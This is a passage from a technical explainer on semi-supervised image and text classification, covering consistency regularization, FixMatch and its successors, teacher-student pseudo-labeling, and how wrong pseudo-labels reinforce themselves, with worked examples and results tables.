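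D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀMr,

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The maximum is at r = εu, where u is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. This is the direction in which D curves most steeply, and the effect is about ½ε²λ₁.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 numbers, so M has over nine million entries for each image. Power iteration finds u without computing those entries. It starts with a random direction d, replaces it with Md, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the part along u grows fastest. For example, if M has eigenvalues of 9 and 1 along the two coordinate axes and d = (0.6, 0.8), then Md = (5.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.99, 0.15), so after one step d already points almost entirely along the first axis.

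The product Md is also available without M. Because the gradient of D is zero at r = 0, its value a tiny distance ξ away in the direction d is approximately ξMd. The whole method is therefore:

1. Change the image by a tiny random amount, ξd.
2. Compute the gradient of D at that point by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as r.
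4. Train the network to make its prediction on x + r match its original prediction on x, treating both r and the original prediction as fixed.

One power iteration was enough in the experiments. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 14.2% with one or two iterations and 14.3% with four. This is partly because M has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues when there are ten classes. At most nine of the 3,072 directions therefore affect the prediction noticeably, and a random change has on average at most about 0.3% of its squared length in those directions.

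Random changes of a fixed size also reduced the error, but by less than virtual adversarial changes did. Miyato and colleagues report that a smaller network had an error of 18.6% with random changes and 14.9% with virtual adversarial ones. Adding entropy minimization to the larger network reduced its error from 14.2% to 13.2%.

The perturbation size ε has to be chosen carefully. On CIFAR-10, the best value produced barely recognizable images. Larger values forced the network to be consistent on images unlike any it will have to classify.

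### Why data augmentation did more

Virtual adversarial training needs no knowledge of what the inputs mean, but it can only make predictions stable in a small neighborhood of each image. Shifting a photograph of a cat by four pixels may change nearly every pixel value, putting the shifted copy far outside that neighborhood. Data augmentation can make these much larger changes because a person knows that the shifted photograph still shows a cat.

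Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* with a method called UDA. For images, they used RandAugment, which randomly picks operations such as rotation, color change and contrast adjustment from a list. For text, they used back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence from English into French and back, usually producing a paraphrase. UDA treats the network's prediction on the original as a fixed target and trains the network to match it on the altered copy.

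They compared augmentations on CIFAR-10, both in ordinary supervised training and in UDA:

| Augmentation | Error, supervised with 50,000 labels | Error, UDA with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of the image | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| RandAugment | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the differences are much larger when most images have no label. Supervised training already has the correct label for every image, whereas UDA depends on augmentation to connect unlabeled images to labeled ones.

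The same pattern appeared in text. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings and 2,500 labels, the error was 50.8% without unlabeled reviews. UDA reduced it to 43.4% by replacing random words and to 41.4% by using back-translation. On film reviews with 20 labels, UDA reduced the error from 43.3% to 25.2%, and from 11.7% to 4.8% when the model started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

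UDA needs many unlabeled examples as well as good augmentation. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 5.4% using 50,000 unlabeled images, but 23.2% using 10,000.

### How a label travels through altered copies

Suppose we have four photographs of the same cat, which appears 0, 6, 12 and 18 pixels from the left edge, and only the first photograph has a label. Augmentation shifts each photograph by up to four pixels left or right.

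Training on the labeled photograph and its shifted copies teaches the network to recognize a cat at positions 0 to 4. Copies of the second photograph cover positions 2 to 10. The network already predicts "cat" for those at 2 to 4, and the consistency penalty extends this prediction to the rest. Copies of the third photograph cover positions 8 to 16, overlapping with those of the second, so the prediction spreads to the third photograph and eventually to the fourth.

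If the photographs were 10 pixels apart, the copies of the first would end at position 4 and those of the second would begin at 6. The chain would break unless the network generalized across the gap. Stronger augmentation, with shifts of up to six pixels, would close the gap.

Xie and colleagues describe this using a graph in which an edge joins two examples if augmentation can turn one into the other. Augmenting only the labeled examples passes their labels only to direct neighbors, while consistency training can pass them through a whole connected component. In their illustration with 15 examples, strong augmentation determines nine labels when applied only to labeled examples and all 15 with consistency training. Weak augmentation determines seven labels in the first case and ten in the second.

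Blum and Mitchell's co-training formula also applies here: after m random labels, the expected share of undecided examples is Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ, where Pⱼ is the share in component j. Each term is at most 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.72, so with k components the undecided share is at most k/(em). For 20 components and 100 labels, this is 7%. Augmentation that merges them into ten components would halve the bound without any new labels. (Xie and colleagues' proof treats equal-sized components as the worst case, which is not always true, but the bound above supports their conclusion that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to k.)

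The argument assumes that altered copies are themselves plausible inputs and that augmentation is reversible and never changes a label. It also assumes that training carries a label along every available edge. Real networks may not do this, and heavily distorted photographs do not look like real ones, so the graph is better as an explanation than as a guarantee. (Later theorems use expansion to give guarantees under weaker assumptions.)

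### When an augmentation changes the label

An augmentation that turns one class into another adds an edge between components that should be separate. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of the digit "6" and 100 of "9", and augmentation turns a fifth of each upside down. The copies that look like a "9" are 80 upright nines with the target "9" and 20 inverted sixes with the target "6". The network cannot distinguish them, so it minimizes its loss on these copies by giving "9" a probability of 0.8.

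Here the network still picks the right class but gives it a lower probability. If augmentation turned 60% of the digits upside down, 60 of the 100 copies that look like a "9" would have the target "6", and the network would learn to classify a "9" as a "6". More unlabeled digits would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Strong augmentation has to change the input a lot without changing the label. Xie and colleagues varied the temperature of back-translation, which controls how random the paraphrases are. At 0, every paraphrase of a sentence was identical, while at 1 the paraphrases varied widely but were barely readable. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. For topic classification, they replaced uninformative words and kept the keywords, since losing a keyword could change the topic.

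### FixMatch

FixMatch combines consistency regularization with hard pseudo-labels and a confidence threshold. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, presented it as a simplification of UDA and similar methods. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take B labeled and μB unlabeled images.
2. Make a weakly augmented copy of each image by shifting it by up to 12.5% of its size and mirroring it half the time.
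3. Compute the cross-entropy between the predictions on the labeled copies and their true labels.
4. Predict class probabilities q for the weak copy of each unlabeled image. If the highest is at least τ, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this step.
5. Make a strongly augmented copy of each remaining image, using several distortions followed by Cutout, and compute the cross-entropy between the prediction on this copy and the pseudo-label.
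6. Add the two losses and update the network, treating the pseudo-labels as fixed.

(Sohn and colleagues left out mirroring for house numbers, where it could make a digit unrecognizable.) The full loss is

L = (1/B) · Σ H(y, p(weak x)) + λ · (1/(μB)) · Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(strong u)),

where x is a labeled image with label y, u is an unlabeled image with pseudo-label q̂, and H is the cross-entropy. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 if it does not. The main experiments used B = 64, μ = 7, τ = 0.95 and λ = 1, which gives 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images per batch.

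The weak copy is easier to classify, so its prediction is more likely to be right. The strong copy gives the network something to learn. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong one, the loss for that image is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. If the loss were computed on the weak copy instead, it would be only 0.03.

### One batch of 512 images

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, 98.13% of unlabeled images passed the threshold at the end of training, and 3.47% of their pseudo-labels were wrong. In an average batch of 448 unlabeled images, about 440 therefore passed, including about 15 with wrong labels, and the other eight had no effect.

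FixMatch sums the unlabeled loss over the images that pass but divides it by all 448. The table below shows the effect. The 440 comes from the experiment, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 64 labeled images | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unlabeled images that pass | 45 | 440 |
| Average loss on their strong copies | 0.80 | 0.30 |
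| Unlabeled loss, divided by 448 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Unlabeled loss if divided by the number that pass | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Total loss in FixMatch | 0.58 | 0.30 |

FixMatch gives each image that passes the confidence threshold a weight of 1/448, so 45 passing images have about a tenth of the influence of 440. If the loss were divided by the number of passing images, the first few pseudo-labels would have the same total influence as the hundreds produced later. FixMatch's unlabeled loss instead grows as the network becomes more confident, which may be why Sohn and colleagues did not need a schedule like the Π-model's. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 produces no pseudo-labels, so only the labeled images train it.

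### Results in 2020

Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch and its competitors with the same code. The table shows average test errors over five random draws of the labeled images, with the standard deviation for FixMatch. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. The supervised baseline used strong augmentation but no unlabeled images.

| Dataset and number of labels | Supervised | UDA | FixMatch |
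|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 64.5% | 29.1% | 11.4% ± 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 5.1% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 79.8% | 59.3% | 50.0% ± 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 35.3% | 24.5% | 23.2% ± 0.1 |
| SVHN, 40 | 43.1% | 52.6% | 7.7% ± 7.7 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% ± 0.2 |

With 250 labels, FixMatch came close to the 4.2% error that Xie and colleagues report for supervised training on all 50,000 labels. It beat UDA by a wide margin with few labels, but only slightly with many. Implementation also affects the results. With 250 labels, UDA had an error of 8.8% in this comparison but 5.4% in its original paper.

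With four labels per class, results depend heavily on chance. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed, and the error ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. A single run of each method is therefore weak evidence of how two methods compare with so few labels.

Another experiment used only one label per class. Across four random draws of labeled images, with four training runs on each, accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 85.3%, with a median of 64.3%. When the labeled images were the most typical of their classes, the median was 78%, but with the least typical ones the network did no better than chance. The choice of image therefore explains the variation, but it doesn't offer a practical way to reduce it, because identifying typical images required training many models on all the labels.

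Smith and Conovaloff (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning*, found that accuracy in the same setting was close to 100% for some classes and close to 0% for others. In one run the network recognized 94.8% of dogs and no cats, and in another, with the same ten labeled images, it recognized 93.2% of cats and no dogs. One label per class is enough only if the network separates the classes, and here it had probably merged cats and dogs into one group, which got one label or the other by chance.

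### Changing the threshold and the augmentation

Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold on one draw of 250 labels from CIFAR-10:

| Threshold | Images that pass at the end | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

They conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. A very low threshold was clearly worse, but the differences between 0.75 and 0.99 are about as large as the variation between draws of labels, so the table does not establish 0.95 as the best value. The dataset is also easy, and nearly every image eventually passes the threshold.

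Augmentation mattered much more. When Sohn and colleagues used weak augmentation for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. Strong augmentation for both made training diverge early. When the copy that supplies the pseudo-label was not augmented, the network overfitted to those labels. Removing either Cutout or all the other strong distortions raised the error from 4.8% to 6.2%.

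Replacing FixMatch's strong augmentation with virtual adversarial changes raised its average error with 250 labels from 5.1% to 32.3%. Virtual adversarial training on its own had an error of 36.0%. The test used a lower confidence threshold, 0.5, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of FixMatch's advantage comes from the knowledge about images built into strong augmentation.

Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the algorithm. When labels were scarce, setting weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, ten times too high or too low reduced accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Raising the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives earlier updates more influence on the current one, increased the error from 4.8% to 22.0%.

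### Successors

FixMatch had the best scores of 2020 on most of these tests, but its successors soon improved on them. Many addressed the same weakness, which is that images below the confidence threshold contribute nothing to training. This matters more on harder tasks. Chen, Tan and colleagues found in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (2023) that on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, about 58% of images had a pseudo-label after 200,000 steps, and 84% at the end.

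*DoubleMatch* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022) added a second consistency penalty that compares the network's internal features for the two copies. This penalty doesn't require a confident class prediction, so it applies to every image. It reduced the error on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels from 23.2% to 21.7%. But on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the error was 14.0%, compared with 11.4% for FixMatch. In the same comparison, the error was 6.5% for DP-SSL and 9.2% for Dash, which adapts the threshold during training. Both methods change how FixMatch creates or selects pseudo-labels.

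FullMatch, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses uncertain images in another way, by training the network on the classes it can rule out. For example, a network may give cat, dog and frog similar probabilities for a picture but give airplane a probability near zero. FullMatch trains the network on that exclusion even when no class comes near the threshold.

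## Who should supply the targets, the model or a teacher?

In the Π-model and FixMatch, the same network supplies the targets and learns from them, so the targets contain both its random and its systematic errors. If a photograph shows a dog, for example, dropout and augmentation make the network's probability for "dog" vary randomly from one pass to the next. Averaging many passes reduces this random error, but it does not correct a systematic error, such as a learned tendency to mistake this breed for a cat.

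A network can also get stuck on its own targets if the consistency loss outweighs the labeled loss. Ouali and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias, in which a model trained on its own errors becomes more certain of them. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the teacher, which supplies the targets, from the student, which trains on them.

### Averaging predictions

Laine and Aila proposed temporal ensembling alongside the Π-model. It keeps a running average Z of the network's predictions for each image and updates it after every epoch with the latest prediction, z:

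Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z.

Z starts at zero, which makes the early averages too low. To correct this, the method divides Z after epoch t by 1 − αᵗ to get the target. For example, with α = 0.6 and a first prediction of 0.8 for "dog", Z is 0.32, and dividing by 0.4 gives a target of 0.8. If the second prediction is 0.5, Z becomes 0.39 and the target is 0.39/0.64 = 0.61.

If the random variation is independent from one epoch to the next, the standard deviation of the average settles at √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times that of a single prediction. For α = 0.6, this factor is one half.

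On SVHN with 500 labels, temporal ensembling had an error of 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for the Π-model. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Temporal ensembling also benefited more from loosely related images. When Laine and Aila added 500,000 random photographs to the fully labeled CIFAR-100, most of which belonged to none of its classes, the error fell from 26.3% to 23.6% with temporal ensembling but only to 25.8% with the Π-model.

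The disadvantage is that each target changes only once per epoch. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. With batches of 256, an epoch takes about 5,000 steps, so an image's target can be thousands of steps out of date.

### Averaging weights

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead of its predictions. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights θ′ change after every training step:

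θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ,

where θₜ are the student's current weights. The student trains on the labels and on the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's, which it treats as fixed.

A past student's share of the average is multiplied by α at every step, so it halves after ln 2/(−ln α) steps. This half-life is about 693 steps for α = 0.999 and 69 steps for α = 0.99. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and old weights should count for less in the average, and 0.999 afterwards.

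Their main comparison gave these average test errors:

| Dataset and number of labels | Supervised | Π-model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| SVHN, all 73,257 | 2.75% | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43% | 27.36% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66% | 13.20% | 12.31% |

All three models were tested with averaged weights, so Mean Teacher's lead must come from using the average as a teacher during training. The lead is large when few images are labeled and disappears when all of them are. But Mean Teacher did not always beat temporal ensembling, which averages predictions instead of weights and had an error of 12.16% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

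On SVHN with 500 labels, adding 500,000 unlabeled digit images reduced Mean Teacher's error from 4.18% to 2.46%, about the same as its error with all 73,257 labels.

Averaging delays the student's systematic errors but does not remove them. If the student learns a wrong rule and keeps it for about 2,100 steps, or three half-lives, seven eighths of the teacher's average comes from versions of the student that follow that rule.

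### A teacher that stays fixed for a whole round

Noisy Student is a version of self-training in which the teacher finishes training before it labels anything. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a teacher on the labeled images.
2. Use it to predict soft labels for the unlabeled images, without augmentation or dropout.
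3. Train a new student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

In preliminary tests on ImageNet, Qizhe Xie and colleagues found that methods in which a network supplies its own targets from the start worked less well. They attribute this to the network's inaccurate and uncertain predictions early in training.

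The unlabeled images came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million. A small network trained on ImageNet classified them, and Xie and colleagues kept those with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class. They duplicated images in classes with too few. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique.

The noise consisted of RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. Without noise, a student that matched the teacher's soft labels could learn nothing more from them.

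The best student classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture trained only on labeled images. The previous record, 86.4%, had required 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

The three rounds reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. The third round also doubled the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images in each batch, so its gain may not come from the better teacher.

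To measure the effect of noise, Xie and colleagues used a smaller network for both teacher and student:

| Training | 1.3 million unlabeled images | 130 million unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No augmentation of unlabeled images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| No noise on unlabeled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise on the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

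Removing the noise eliminated most or all of the gain. Some of the other differences are small, such as 0.2 percentage points, which is 100 of the 50,000 validation images.

Starting the student from new random weights can also help. In one test, a student that started with its teacher's weights stayed at the teacher's accuracy of 86.4%, while one trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

The evidence for using a larger student is weaker. With a teacher of 5.3 million parameters, a student of the same size reached 77.9% accuracy and a student with 7.8 million parameters reached 79.5%. But the larger network reached 79.2% when trained on labeled images alone, so most of its lead over the smaller student came from its size.

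### A teacher that learns from the student's results

A fixed teacher cannot adjust its pseudo-labels if they turn out to be harmful. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, train the teacher alongside the student and use the student's performance on labeled images as feedback. The teacher samples a pseudo-label for an unlabeled image, and the student takes one training step on it. The feedback is then

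h = η · (gradient of the new student's labeled loss) · (gradient of the old student's pseudo-label loss),

where η is the student's learning rate and the product of the two gradients is a dot product. If h is positive, the gradients point in similar directions, so the step on the pseudo-label also tended to reduce the labeled loss. The teacher then raises the probability of that pseudo-label for that image. If h is negative, it lowers it.

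For example, suppose a student spam filter has a weight of zero for every word, so it gives each email a spam probability of 0.5. A labeled spam email contains only "prize", and an unlabeled email contains "prize" and "claim". After the student takes a small training step, the gradient on the labeled email is about (−0.5, 0) for the two words. The pseudo-label "spam" gives the unlabeled email a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5), so the dot product is about 0.25 and the teacher becomes more likely to choose "spam". With the pseudo-label "not spam", the dot product is about −0.25.

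An unlabeled email containing only "invoice" shares no weights with the labeled email, so the teacher receives zero feedback whichever label it assigns. Examples share many more weights in a neural network, but the feedback may still be weak for images unlike any labeled one.

Pham and colleagues replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, because the product ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000, which made training unstable. The teacher also trained on the labeled images and with UDA. The student did not train directly on true labels until a short final phase.

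Meta Pseudo Labels reached 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.8 points higher than Noisy Student, with the same architecture and unlabeled images. But the image resolution and training procedure also differed, so feedback from the student to the teacher may not account for the whole gain.

A version of Meta Pseudo Labels that needs less computation allows a better comparison with Noisy Student. A large teacher labels all the images in advance, and a small network learns from the student's feedback how to adjust those labels. According to Pham and colleagues, this adjustment is the only difference from Noisy Student. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.8% to 86.9% in a single run, and on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 98.6%. On SVHN, the difference was within the variation between runs.

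*Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) describes a version with no separate teacher. One network trains on its own pseudo-labels, then makes a second update that depends on how the first affected its performance on labeled examples. This saves memory, but the targets again come from the network being trained.

### The pioneer student

In many methods based on FixMatch, the teacher is a copy of the current student. *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives one set of weights two conflicting tasks. The teacher must fit the training images closely enough to label them correctly, while the student must be robust to strong augmentation.

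They tested this with FreeMatch, a successor to FixMatch that adapts the confidence threshold during training, on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class. They first varied augmentation strength while the network produced its own pseudo-labels. They then recorded the pseudo-labels from a complete run with standard augmentation and used them to train a new network with heavy augmentation, with the data in the same order.

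| Source of pseudo-labels | Augmentation | Pseudo-label accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | Mild | 77.97% | 78.13% |
| The network itself | Standard | 77.92% | 78.46% |
| The network itself | Heavy | 75.25% | 76.27% |
| Recorded from the standard run | Heavy | 77.92% | 78.80% |

Heavy augmentation reduced accuracy only when the network labeled its own images. This supports the argument that the pseudo-labels cause the drop, not an inability to learn from heavily distorted images. The gain of 0.34 points over the standard run is smaller than FreeMatch's usual variation between runs, so the test does not show that heavy augmentation is better.

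The proposed solution adds another network, the pioneer student, which trains on the teacher's pseudo-labels with heavy augmentation and does not use the labeled images. After a warm-up period, its weights replace those of both the ordinary student and the teacher every 5,000 steps in a 200,000-step training run. Without these replacements, the final accuracy was close to FreeMatch's.

With two labels per class on CIFAR-100, the pioneer student raised FixMatch's accuracy from 70.4% to 74.0% and FreeMatch's from 78.5% to 80.8%. On ImageNet, it raised FreeMatch's accuracy from 54.7% to 60.0% with ten labels per class, but lowered it from 72.6% to 66.7% with 100. Adding the ordinary student's gradient to the pioneer's updates raised accuracy with 100 labels per class to 73.2%.

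The conflict between fitting and augmentation explains only part of the gain. Han and colleagues also argue that a few labeled images can pull the weights towards a solution that suits them but not the unlabeled images. On CIFAR-100, a pioneer gained 0.6 points when it used heavy augmentation and also trained on the labels, and 2.1 points when it used standard augmentation and ignored the labels. On photographs of aircraft, the corresponding gains were 3.0 and 1.1 points. All these experiments used directly copied teachers, so they do not show how much Mean Teacher's slower averaging would reduce the conflict.

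### Costs and shared errors

More separation usually costs more memory or training time:

| Method | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | One stored number per image and class | One pass per image, about twice as fast as the Π-model |
| Mean Teacher | A second set of weights | A second pass through the network, without gradients |
| Noisy Student | One network at a time, if the teacher's labels are saved | A full training run per round, or about six days on 2,048 processor cores for the largest network |
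| Meta Pseudo Labels | Two networks, both in training | About 11 days on 2,048 cores for the same architecture |
| Pioneer student | 18–36% more than without it | 20–36% more time per step |

For ImageNet, temporal ensembling would store about 1.3 billion numbers, though they can be kept on disk. Extra training time does not explain the pioneer student's gain, since it still reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when its total training time matched FreeMatch's.

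None of these methods gives the teacher labeled examples that are independent of the student's. Suppose every labeled cow stands on grass and every labeled horse on sand, and the teacher has learned to classify any large animal on grass as a cow. It then mislabels an unlabeled horse in a meadow as a cow. Averaging preserves this error because the network makes it consistently, and a new student in the next round learns it from the old one. A pioneer student also trains on the wrong label.

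Feedback from labeled images may even reinforce the error. Training on the horse as a "cow" strengthens the link between grass and cows. This reduces the loss on the labeled cows, so the teacher becomes more likely to repeat the label. A labeled horse on grass would give the opposite feedback.

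## Why do wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves, and what limits it?

A model that trains on a wrong pseudo-label becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. Suppose a spam filter has a confidence threshold of 0.95 and gives the word "verify" a weight of 3.2, which alone gives a spam probability of 0.961. A genuine email from a bank contains "verify" and "statement", which has a weight of 0. The filter's confidence exceeds the threshold, so it gives the email the pseudo-label "spam".

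If nothing else changes the two weights, 100 training steps of size 1 on this email bring them to about 4.3 and 1.1, and its spam probability to 0.996. Another genuine email contains "verify" and "thanks", which has a weight of −0.6. The higher weight of "verify" raises the second email's spam probability from 0.931, which was too low for a pseudo-label, to 0.976, which is high enough. Training on that email as spam then raises the weight of "verify" again, in a loop called confirmation bias.

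A labeled example can stop this reinforcement. When the model gives an email a spam probability of 0.961, the pseudo-label "spam" raises each weight by 0.039 per step. A labeled genuine email with the same probability lowers each weight by 0.961, more than 24 times as much. Confirmation bias is therefore most dangerous for inputs unlike any labeled example.

### Memorized errors, absorbed classes and drift

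A single wrong label that a network has memorized does little harm to other images, but the network will hardly ever correct it.

The damage is greater when one class absorbs another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, noticed that early in training a network may assign most unlabeled images to one class, depending on its random initial weights. The other classes then get few pseudo-labels, so the network learns little about them and predicts them even less often. The one-label-per-class runs that recognized nearly all dogs and no cats probably went wrong in this way. (Language models that train on their own majority answers can collapse too.)

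Semantic drift affects programs that collect lists of terms from text. Such a program might use known city names to find phrases like "mayor of", then use those phrases to find more city names. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that drifts into flowers after it takes in "Iris" and "Rose". Drift can begin without a wrong label, because both names are correct entries but are also flowers, so the phrases found with them can also fit "tulip".

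McIntosh and Curran collected 1,000 terms for each of ten categories, such as diseases and drugs, from about 16 million medical abstracts. With their better algorithm, 90.3% of the first 200 terms belonged to the category, but only 62.0% of the last 200 did.

### How fast wrong labels spread between two views

The expansion theorem for co-training assumes that the learners never label a negative example as positive. Balcan and colleagues also give approximate equations for what happens when they do. Let c be the share of positive examples that at least one learner labels positive, and o the share of negative examples that at least one learner wrongly labels positive. In a share η of examples, one view looks positive and the other negative, so labels can cross between the classes. The changes in one round are

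Δc = ε · c(1 − c) + η · Δo
Δo = ε · o(1 − o) + η · Δc,

where ε is the expansion rate and neither share can exceed 1. The first term is growth within a class, which slows as the class fills up. The second is leakage from the other class.

Each change depends on the other, but substituting one equation into the other gives

Δc = ε[c(1 − c) + η · o(1 − o)]/(1 − η²)
Δo = ε[o(1 − o) + η · c(1 − c)]/(1 − η²).

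If the classes are equally common and every example without a positive label counts as negative, accuracy is (c + 1 − o)/2. Its change per round is half of Δc − Δo, which simplifies to

ε(c − o)(1 − c − o)/(2(1 + η)).

Since c starts out larger than o, accuracy rises while c + o is below 1 and falls afterwards. Balcan and colleagues state this turning point but omit the calculation. The noise rate η determines how many wrong labels there are by the turning point, but does not move it.

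The table starts with 5% of the positive examples and no negative ones, and uses ε = 1.

| Round | Correct coverage c, η = 0.1 | Wrong coverage o, η = 0.1 | Accuracy, η = 0.1 | Correct coverage c, η = 0.01 | Wrong coverage o, η = 0.01 | Accuracy, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 52.5% | 5% | 0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 58.5% | 19% | 0.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 58% | 13% | 72.6% | 56% | 1% | 77.4% |
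| 5 | 83% | 26% | 78.7% | 81% | 3% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 99% | 47% | 76.2% | 96% | 6% | 95.4% |
| 7 | 100% | 72% | 64.1% | 100% | 11% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 92% | 54.0% | 100% | 21% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 60% | 70.0% |

With η = 0.001, accuracy also peaks, at 99.4% in round 7, and then falls. Wrong coverage passes 50% in round 7, 10 or 13, depending on the noise rate. It roughly doubles each round while it is small, so cutting the noise rate by a factor of ten delays the collapse by only about three rounds.

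Balcan and colleagues also ran simulations at these three noise rates. Each view had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters, and each cluster in one view had three random connections to clusters in the other. A connection led to the wrong class with probability η. Correct coverage rose exponentially, and accuracy on the negative examples fell exponentially after a delay. Overall accuracy began to drop at roughly the point where c + o = 1, as the equations predict. The plots run to rounds 8, 10 and 14, which is consistent with accuracy collapsing later when there is less noise. These round numbers can't be compared with those in the table, because the table's starting point and expansion rate are invented.

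### Mixup and a minimum number of correct labels

Arazo and colleagues tested two ways to reduce confirmation bias in a network that trains on its own soft pseudo-labels. One is mixup, which blends two random images and their labels:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂
y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂,

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, and the images show a cat and a frog, each pixel is 70% from the cat photograph and 30% from the frog photograph. The target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "frog".

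Mixup makes a wrong label harder to memorize because the image appears in a different blend each time. It also discourages extreme confidence, since most targets split the probability between classes. This improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right.

The other change guarantees at least 16 labeled images in each batch of 100. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, a random batch contains only about one. The table shows the error on held-out images:

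| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With at least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, neither change was enough alone. More labeled images per batch did not always help. Requiring at least 64 raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same 500 images too often.

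Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. This certainty rose sharply during naive pseudo-labeling and less with mixup.

The remedy worked better in some networks than in others. In a wide residual network with 500 labels, the error with both changes was 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues found that this network fit wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labeled images. Adding light dropout and random color changes reduced the error to 10.9%.

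### Separate thresholds for each class

A high fixed threshold can leave a class with almost no pseudo-labels even if the class is common and easy to recognize. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows this for two equally common classes, each with a normal distribution. If their means are −1 and 1 and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, the boundary between them is at 0. Early in training, the model's confidence rises slowly with distance from that boundary, and an example has to be 2.94 away from it to reach a confidence of 0.95. This is 1.9 standard deviations beyond the mean of the wide class but 3.9 beyond that of the narrow one. About 2.6% of the wide class passes, compared with 0.005% of the narrow class. With a threshold of 0.8, the shares would be 35% and 22%.

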